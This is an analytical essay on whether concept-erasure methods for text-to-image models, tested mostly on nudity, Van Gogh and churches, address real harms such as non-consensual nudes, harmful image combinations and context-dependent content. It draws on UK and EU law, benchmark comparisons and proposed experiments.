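These laws provide a way to check how well the standard test concepts match a real harm. The table below shows how the law of England and Wales applies to six pictures. It assumes each erasure works perfectly, so one model can't draw exposed bodies and the other can't draw one celebrity from her name.

| Realistic picture | Creating it is an offense? | "Nudity" erased | Celebrity erased |
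|---|---|---|---|
| Nude of the celebrity, without consent | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same picture, with consent | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nude of a private person made from a photo, without consent | Yes | Blocked | Allowed |
| Celebrity in underwear, without consent | Usually | Allowed | Blocked |
| Nude of an invented person | No | Blocked | Allowed |
| Ordinary portrait of the celebrity | No | Allowed | Blocked |

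Each erasure matches the law in three of the six cases. The thought experiment is meant to show that neither can distinguish the first picture from the second. The other mistakes happen because each method removes only half of what defines the offense. Erasing the combination of nudity and the celebrity would correctly allow the invented nude and the ordinary portrait, but it would still treat the first two pictures alike.

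Even apart from consent, nudity doesn't match the legal category. For intimate images, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines an "intimate state" to include genitals, buttocks or breasts covered only by underwear, as well as sexual acts and using the toilet. The definition excludes most things that people ordinarily see in public, so a picture of someone in a bikini on a beach would probably not count. A detector of exposed body parts could miss a picture that shows an intimate state, and it can't apply the exception for what is ordinarily seen in public.

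The private person's case matters most for nudification apps, which alter an uploaded photograph to make the person in it appear naked. The face comes from the photograph, so the model doesn't need to have been trained on pictures of that person, and removing a celebrity's name from the model would not help. Removing the model's ability to generate naked bodies could help, although tests that start from a text prompt don't show how well.

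Many victims are also much less famous than the celebrities in erasure tests. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Using a broad measure, they counted 50 members as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time of the search. For 22 members, the search found pages with links to nudification tools next to their biography or portrait. Someone who uses such a link needs only the portrait, even if the model's training data included few pictures of the politician.

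### Judging an image against the request

Researchers have also tried to include some context in the judgment itself. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, compare each image with the prompt that produced it. They argue that what counts as unsafe is "highly contextual" and depends on the product, its audience and social expectations. If $H$ measures how harmful a text or image is, harm amplification occurs when

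$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau,$$

where $t$ is the prompt, $i$ is the image and $\tau$ is a threshold that the people responsible for the product choose. Suppose a nude image scores 0.8 and the threshold is 0.2. If the user asked for a model walking along a beach, a prompt that scores 0.1, the image is a case of amplification. If the user asked for a nude and the prompt also scores 0.8, the same image isn't.

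Hao and colleagues tested three ways to detect amplification. The first sorts prompts into five groups by how harmful they are and flags an image if it is unusually harmful for its group. The researchers determined what was usual using images from nearly 500,000 prompts. The second rates prompts and images on the same five-level scale of harm and flags an image that rates higher than its prompt. The third uses CLIP, rather than dedicated safety classifiers, to measure whether the image is closer than the prompt to words such as "porn" or "blood".

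The test used 1,125 prompt-image pairs from a public contest in which people looked for failures in image generators. Five or six trained raters labeled the prompt and the image in each pair separately, and a pair counted as amplification if a larger share of raters considered the image harmful than considered the prompt harmful. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Method | Sexual content | Violence |
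|---|---|---|
| Unusual for its group | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.46 / 0.83 |
| Higher level than the prompt | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.55 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.59 / 0.92 | 0.32 / 0.57 |

The first two methods detected sexual amplification well, but all three detected violence poorly. More than half of the first method's detections of violence were false alarms. The CLIP results are somewhat inflated because Hao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on the same data. The raters labeled sexual amplification significantly more often in images of women than in images of men, but the rates for violence did not differ significantly.

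The measure suits cases where a user asks for something innocent and receives something explicit. The I2P nudity test covers much the same problem, and erasure can be a good remedy for it. But the measure can't distinguish images made with consent from those made without it. The colleague who explicitly requests a nude of the actress gets what the prompt describes, so there is no amplification, and the studio's identical request gets the same score. The request is part of the context, but it doesn't show whether the person in the picture has agreed.

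### Harmless pictures side by side

An image can also become harmful because of the images next to it. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, give the example of three pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each is acceptable alone, but together they suggest suicide by overdose. An erasure method can at least try to target a harmful combination within one image, but here the model can generate each picture separately, from a prompt that doesn't mention the other two.

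Lv and colleagues built a dataset of 1,434 such unsafe sets in seven categories, including self-harm, hate and financial crime, and added an equal number of safe sets. For most of the unsafe sets, a language model generated a harmful scene and split it into harmless parts, which two image generators drew. The researchers trained their own detector, MiShield-8B, on 80% of the data and compared it with existing systems on the rest. The results below are percentages.

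| System | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6 | 99.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 67.3 |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0 | 90.2 |

The moderation service missed about five sixths of the unsafe sets. It was designed for single images, so the researchers had to paste each set into one picture. The large general models did much better when they received the images separately. Claude caught the most unsafe sets but also flagged nearly a third of the safe ones. When the researchers pasted the images together for the general models too, Claude's detection rate fell to 64.1% and GPT-5.4's to 58.5%, so part of the difficulty comes from how a system receives the images.

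MiShield had the best balance, but it had trained on sets from the same source as the test, and real posts may be less tidy. In a check of 200 test sets, human annotators agreed with its labels 88% of the time. It sometimes wrongly inferred danger by connecting harmless things that looked suspicious, and sometimes treated real danger as harmless, for example by mistaking pills and a digital scale for sweets and their packaging.

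The labels also leave out part of the context. The pictures of the pills, the bottle and the man could be a storyboard for a suicide-prevention film. A detector that receives all three has more information than an image model that draws them one at a time, but it still has no information about who is publishing them or why. Erasure could stop a model from producing the set only by removing its ability to draw pills, bottles or men lying down.

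### The same picture in different places

Legal judgments of the same image vary by place. Creating a realistic picture of a woman in her underwear without her consent would usually be an offense in England and Wales, but the European Union's ban excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts and shows no explicit sexual activity. The offense doesn't extend to the whole United Kingdom. According to the online-safety organization SWGfL, the governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland are still considering similar laws.

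Differences in law are only indirect evidence of differences in culture, and research on how people in different cultures judge generated images is harder to find. Hao and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Qadri and colleagues had South Asian community experts write prompts and assess the resulting images. The study found that image models can reproduce harmful portrayals of cultures and add to people's experience of marginalization. This suggests people from a culture notice problems outsiders could miss, but the study doesn't measure how often people from different cultures disagree about the same image. The survey by Rastogi and colleagues collected many judgments of the same images, but it compared raters by gender and ethnicity, which is only a rough guide to differences between cultures.

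Lv and colleagues list culture-specific symbols among the things their dataset may lack. A symbol with two meanings is a harder problem for erasure than one missing from a dataset. The swastika is a Nazi emblem in much of Europe and a religious symbol for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains. Removing it from a model's weights removes it for a temple's website in India as well as for a neo-Nazi in Germany. But a company that runs its own service can apply different rules in the two countries.

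### Whether erasure should have to handle context

A defender of erasure can reasonably argue that an erasure method only has to remove the concept its developer chose, and that these harms should be left to safeguards with access to the relevant facts. A company can verify that the person in a picture is the account holder, a platform can see which images appear together, and a court can hear evidence about consent. The European Union's recitals reflect this division of labor. Their examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. The list is open-ended and doesn't mention concept erasure. For systems intended to produce intimate images, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

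On this view, erasure is one layer among several, and it would be unfair to judge it by harms that only the other layers can detect. This argument works well for a company that controls its own servers. It also implies that such a company may need erasure less, since it can apply rules that distinguish the studio from the colleague.

The reply is weaker for models that anyone can download, and the case for erasure is strongest for those models. A user who runs the model at home has no account to suspend, can remove the filters, and doesn't have to show anyone a consent form. The law still applies, but often only after the image has been made. Shultz and colleagues criticize the European rules in force before the new ban for applying only after the harm is done and relying on victims to find and report the images. The American rules also start with a report from the victim or a representative,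 after which a platform has 48 hours to remove the image. Removing an image can limit how far it spreads, but it doesn't stop anyone from creating it.

New rules for suppliers are meant to act earlier, but their results are uncertain. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3 that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the European Union. The ban had been in force for only a day, so this says little about its eventual effect. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. The recitals already mention open-source releases, but only as a factor in deciding which corrective measures are reasonable.

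With an open model, a developer who wants the weights themselves to prevent non-consensual nudes has to block consensual ones too. This may be worth it, and it could also help the developer legally. In England and Wales, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offense to make or supply a generator of purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The offense has been in force since June 29, 2026, and covers programs and electronic information, which seems to include model weights. It applies if a reasonable person would conclude that the supplier meant the generator to be used for making such images, so a general-purpose image model may fall outside it. Suppliers also have a defense if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent.

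Erasing nudity before release could plausibly be one of those steps, but the section doesn't list any. The European Union's recitals are more specific about how well a safeguard must work. It must account for foreseeable attempts to get around it "without significant technical modification". An erasure that fails when a user rewords the prompt would probably not meet that standard. It is less clear whether an erasure meets it if bringing nudity back takes an automated search for the right embedding, or further training on a few hundred pictures, because either might count as a significant modification.

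## Did the choice of test concepts shape the methods?

Existing methods remove things that have a name and a typical look better than they remove harms that depend on combinations, roles or context. One explanation is that researchers tested on nudity, Van Gogh and churches, and so built methods that suit nudity, Van Gogh and churches. In full, the argument runs:

1. Papers test mostly on the same few concepts.
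2. Researchers develop, compare and publish methods by their scores on those concepts.
3. Those concepts share features that many harms lack.
4. Because of the tests, methods came to rely on those features.
5. Progress on the tests therefore overstates progress on other harms.

Premise 4 is a causal claim, so it is the hardest to establish. The conclusion could be true without it. For example, if hate is simply harder to erase than nudity, a method's high score on nudity is still a poor guide to how well it erases hate.

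### Shared concepts and shared scores

Premise 1 is well supported. All nineteen papers that Wei and colleagues list test unsafe content, artists' styles or objects. The range may be growing, since the newest methods on the list cover seven kinds of unsafe content, but researchers also keep using the old concepts on models they no longer suit. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested their method, DVE, on FLUX.1-dev with 50 prompts, erasing Van Gogh's style among others. Without erasure, a style classifier never ranked Van Gogh first, and he was among its top five guesses for only 22% of the images. DVE lowered the top-five figure to 10% and ESD lowered it to 8%, a difference of one image in 50.

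There is also good evidence that researchers compare methods by these scores. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, OCE, with seven earlier ones on the CIFAR-10 objects, three famous painters and up to 100 celebrities. Standard concepts also guide development. To find out what each part of AEGIS contributes, Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured how easily an attack could bring back nudity. Without one central part, the attack's success rate rose from 8% to 52%. Sun and colleagues ran similar experiments on objects and celebrities.

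It is harder to know how much the scores matter for publication, because rejected papers are rarely public. Researchers also compete on other things, such as speed. OCE, for example, can erase 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. Xie and colleagues describe the literature as fragmented, with no unified framework for comparing methods, which suggests that the shared tests have less influence than premise 2 implies.

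### Research on benchmarks in other fields

Critics of machine learning raised similar concerns before concept erasure existed. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers treat datasets such as ImageNet as measures of general progress, although any dataset covers only a limited set of tasks chosen for particular reasons. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examines which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Most research communities increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, and researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. Erasure researchers likewise took their test objects from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which were made for image recognition.

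Concentrating on a few test concepts doesn't necessarily make the results misleading. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by closely following the procedure used for the original. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the original set generally did best on the new one. Years of reusing one test set had not led researchers to the wrong models, at least for images of the same kind.

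The evidence is less encouraging for other kinds of images. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested ImageNet models on six practical tasks, including some with images from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several tasks, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. These studies concern classifiers, so they are only an analogy for erasure, but they suggest the Van Gogh test may be a fair guide to other painters and a poor one to hateful images.

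### What the standard concepts have in common

The standard concepts largely fit the four assumptions behind erasure methods: they have a name and a harmless substitute, can be separated from other concepts, and are unwanted wherever they appear. Substitutes for them are easy to choose. DVE uses a broader category, such as "building" for a church or "fruit" for a banana, or something similar but clearly distinct. Substitutes chosen by a language model worked about as well. The choice is less obvious for a picture of a child drinking wine, because either the wine could become juice or the child could become an adult. Sun and colleagues list relational and compositional concepts among those that need further work.

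The objection to premise 3 is that the standard concepts don't all share these features. Nudity is acceptable in a medical textbook, and a church has much in common with other buildings. In some ways nudity is closer to violence than to Van Gogh's style, because nudity and violence can both appear without being named and both have legitimate uses. The premise holds best for names and substitutes, which all the standard concepts have.

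### Design choices made for particular concepts

The most direct evidence for premise 4 comes from the reasons researchers give for their designs. Gandikota and colleagues recommend the ESD-x variant of ESD for styles, which should disappear when the prompt names the artist. They recommend another variant, ESD-u, for nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They illustrated the first recommendation with Van Gogh and tested the second on nudity. Classifiers flagged 35% of the images the unedited model generated from I2P's sexual prompts. Erasing the word "nudity" at three times the normal strength reduced this to 23% with ESD-x and 12% with ESD-u.

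A developer who wants to remove violence would probably choose ESD-u, since violence, like nudity, can appear without being named in the prompt. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, ESD-x removed more than twice as much violence and horror as ESD-u, which did better only on nudity. Researchers had used nudity to justify choosing ESD-u, but it was the wrong choice for violence and horror, at least with the settings in that test. This is the clearest case of a standard test concept shaping a method in a way that made it less effective against other harms.

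AEGIS also began with nudity. Li and colleagues erased the word "nudity" with ESD and found that the model's predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". They concluded that a method should target the center of a group of related words, and they designed AEGIS to find that center. AEGIS also worked on Van Gogh and churches, so the idea isn't limited to nudity. It is less clear whether hate has such a center, since hateful images often come from combinations of ordinary words.

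Other methods need different settings for different types of concept. OCE multiplies a cross-attention matrix $W$ by a matrix $P$ that rotates its outputs without changing their lengths or the angles between them. It computes $P$ by factorizing

$$M=-\lambda_e R\,(I-R_*)+W\big(\lambda_0K_0+\lambda_r C_nC_n^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

The matrices $R$ and $R_*$ project onto the directions of the target and its substitute, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $K_0$ summarizes the text embeddings of everyday captions, and $C_n$ contains the embeddings of nearby concepts to preserve. The numbers $\lambda_e$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_r$ set the strength of the three parts. The next table shows how Sun and colleagues balanced erasure against general preservation.

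| Target | Erasure, $\lambda_e$ | General preservation, $\lambda_0$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| One style | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 celebrities | 1,500 | 50 | 30 |
| 50 celebrities | 1,200 | 50 | 24 |
| 100 celebrities | 900 | 50 | 18 |

The ratio varies sixfold across the standard concepts, so a developer who wants to erase violence can't tell from these settings where to start. But the use of different settings doesn't prove that a single setting would have failed.

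DVE is evidence that a single setting can work. At each step, it computes the difference $\Delta v$ between the model's predictions for the substitute and for the target. It then measures how far the prediction $v$ for the user's prompt points in that direction:

$$s=\frac{v\cdot\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|},\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v+\gamma(\tau-s)\frac{\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}\quad\text{if } s<\tau$$

If $s$ is low enough, the image is heading toward the target and DVE corrects the prediction. Otherwise, DVE leaves the prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings, $\gamma=3$ and $\tau=-15$, for nudity, objects and styles. The number of exposed body parts detected on I2P fell from 605 to 146, and recognition of erased objects fell from 88.3% to 3.3%.

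However, the published comparison of DVE's settings uses nudity. With $\tau=0$, only 52 body parts remained, but images matched their prompts less well. The chosen setting therefore reflects a balance between removing nudity and preserving image quality. It carried over to objects, which is evidence that it was not closely tuned to one concept, but objects are standard test concepts too.

### Do the same methods win on every concept?

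The choice of test concepts would matter less if a method's rank on one type of concept predicted its rank on others. The table uses results from the EMMA benchmark to rank four methods, all applied to the same base model, by how rarely the target concept appeared when the prompt named it.

| Method | Objects | Unsafe content | Celebrities | Styles | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
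| ESD | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| UCE | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ablating Concepts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ablating Concepts ranks last on all five types of concept, but the order of the other three methods changes from type to type. Three pairs of methods and ten pairs of types give 30 comparisons. In 18 of these, the method that did better on one type did worse on the other. Random orders would give 15 on average. Among these three methods, rank on one type therefore barely predicts rank on another.

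Some of the gaps between methods are tiny. MACE leads ESD on unsafe content by 0.9 percentage points, or about two images if each of the seven categories had one prompt and 30 images. Prompts can also matter as much as concepts. MACE ranked first on unsafe content when the prompts were names, but last when they were long descriptions.

Among the seven methods compared with OCE, rankings also change within a single type of concept. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 between Van Gogh and Picasso but only 0.36 between Van Gogh and Monet. The ranking on the ten objects had a correlation of 0.14 with the ranking on Van Gogh and 0.57 with the ranking on Monet, so objects predicted the order for Monet better than Van Gogh did. MACE came first on objects, second on Monet and sixth on Van Gogh. These correlations use CLIP's classification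 accuracy for objects and the CLIP score for styles, which may explain part of the disagreement between objects and styles.

Results also differ between benchmarks on whether Ablating Concepts works better for celebrities or styles. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, the method left the target in 2.2% of images for celebrities and 41.3% for styles. In EMMA, the figures were 29.0% for celebrities and 13.6% for styles. Such unstable rankings are a good reason to distrust a test on one or two concepts. They are weaker evidence that researchers have fitted their methods to those concepts, because noise and differences between scorers would also make rankings unstable.

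DVE's developers report a cleaner example of a test that fails to separate two methods. On I2P, a simple negative prompt left 163 exposed body parts, close to DVE's 146. On objects, the negative prompt left 82.9% of targets recognizable and DVE only 3.3%. A researcher who tested only nudity would have considered the two methods nearly equal. But the prompts also differ. I2P prompts often don't mention nudity, whereas the object prompts name the object, and Zhang and colleagues think that naming it largely cancels out the negative prompt. Because nudity and objects are usually tested with these different kinds of prompt, it is hard to tell whether the concept or the wording explains the results.

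### Has progress on nudity carried over?

Kil and colleagues tested several methods on all seven I2P categories, and their results provide a check on the argument's conclusion. The table compares success rates for sexual content with the average for the other six categories.

| Method | Sexual content (%) | Other six categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 68.3 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 60.0 | 29.4 |
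| RECE | 61.7 | 33.6 |
| SAFREE | 83.3 | 49.7 |
| TRCE | 98.3 | 59.2 |
| EBSG | 98.3 | 69.4 |

Success is much higher for sexual content than for the other six categories of harm, but the improvement is similar. From the unedited model to TRCE, success rose by 30 points for sexual content and by almost exactly as much for the other six. Methods that did better on sexual content also tended to do better on the rest. For broad harms, then, the field has learned to erase more than nudity.

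The table doesn't show that testing on nudity is enough, though. According to Wei and colleagues, TRCE's developers tested it on all seven unsafe categories, so its gains on the other six may result from wider testing. EBSG equals TRCE on sexual content but beats it by ten points elsewhere, a difference that a nudity test would have missed. None of the categories covers combinations, roles or consent as such, so the conclusion could still be right about those.

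### Other explanations

Methods may depend on names because text-to-image models do. ESD's formula reverses classifier-free guidance, which these models already used, and Gandikota and colleagues cite earlier work that combined concepts by adding and subtracting the model's predictions. Text also has practical advantages. ESD needs no new training images, and Xie and colleagues note that edits to the text encoder are lightweight and often work across models. The best evidence for this explanation is Safe Latent Diffusion, which still takes a list of words even though its developers tested it on seven kinds of harm from the start.

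Another possible explanation is that complaints about unwanted nudity and the imitation of living artists led researchers to both the test concepts and the methods. On this view, ESD-x suits named styles because artists wanted protection from prompts that used their names, not because a benchmark favored it. This explains the early papers well, but it doesn't explain why researchers still erase churches, or why they use Van Gogh so much more often than a living illustrator.

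Researchers keep using the same concepts because they need to compare methods. This explanation is compatible with premise 4, since a test that is useful for comparison can also influence how researchers design methods. The need for comparison even makes that influence more likely, because a researcher who expects a comparison on nudity has a reason to tune for nudity.

Some harms may also be hard for any method to prevent. This is certain when an image is harmful only because of its context, and no choice of test concepts could have changed that. It is plausible for combinations of concepts, since CoGFD, a method designed for them, prevented fewer harmful pairs than ESD or UCE in the TwoHamsters test. It is less convincing for violence and shocking content. EBSG reached success rates of about 90% on these once its developers had described the parts of each category, so part of the earlier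 difficulty seems to have come from the methods.

Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for settings and for choices between variants, as with ESD-u and violence. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the tests caused the methods to rely on text.

### Evidence that could decide between them

A direct experiment would tune the same method twice with equal effort, once on nudity and once on violence, and then test both versions on new prompts for both harms. Let $S(a\mid b)$ be the success rate on harm $a$ after tuning on harm $b$. The share of the gap that comes from the choice of test is then

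$$r=\frac{S(\text{violence}\mid\text{violence})-S(\text{violence}\mid\text{nudity})}{S(\text{nudity}\mid\text{nudity})-S(\text{violence}\mid\text{nudity})}$$

A value near 1 would support premise 4, and a value near 0 would suggest that violence is harder to erase whatever concepts researchers tune on. In the closest existing result, tuning EBSG separately for each category instead of sharing one setting improved average success by less than eight points.

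This experiment would measure how tests affect settings, not how they affect the ideas that researchers pursue. To study the effect on ideas, one could compare methods from the same year whose developers had tested them on different harms. The comparison would use one base model, one judge and harms that none of the developers had used. If methods with broader original tests did better on the new harms, that would support premise 4, although more ambitious researchers might both choose broader tests and build better methods.

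Researchers could examine the role of text by erasing the same harm in two ways, from its name and from pairs of images with and without it, as VisualErase does for nudity. If the image pairs worked much better for violence, relying on names would be a real limitation that wider testing might have revealed sooner. Names would not be the main obstacle if the image pairs worked no better.

A useful baseline for combinations could be a small model trained from scratch on data that includes children and wine but no picture of the two together. If it still drew a child drinking wine on request, the harm would come from the model's general ability to combine things, and new test concepts alone would not make that harm much easier to erase.
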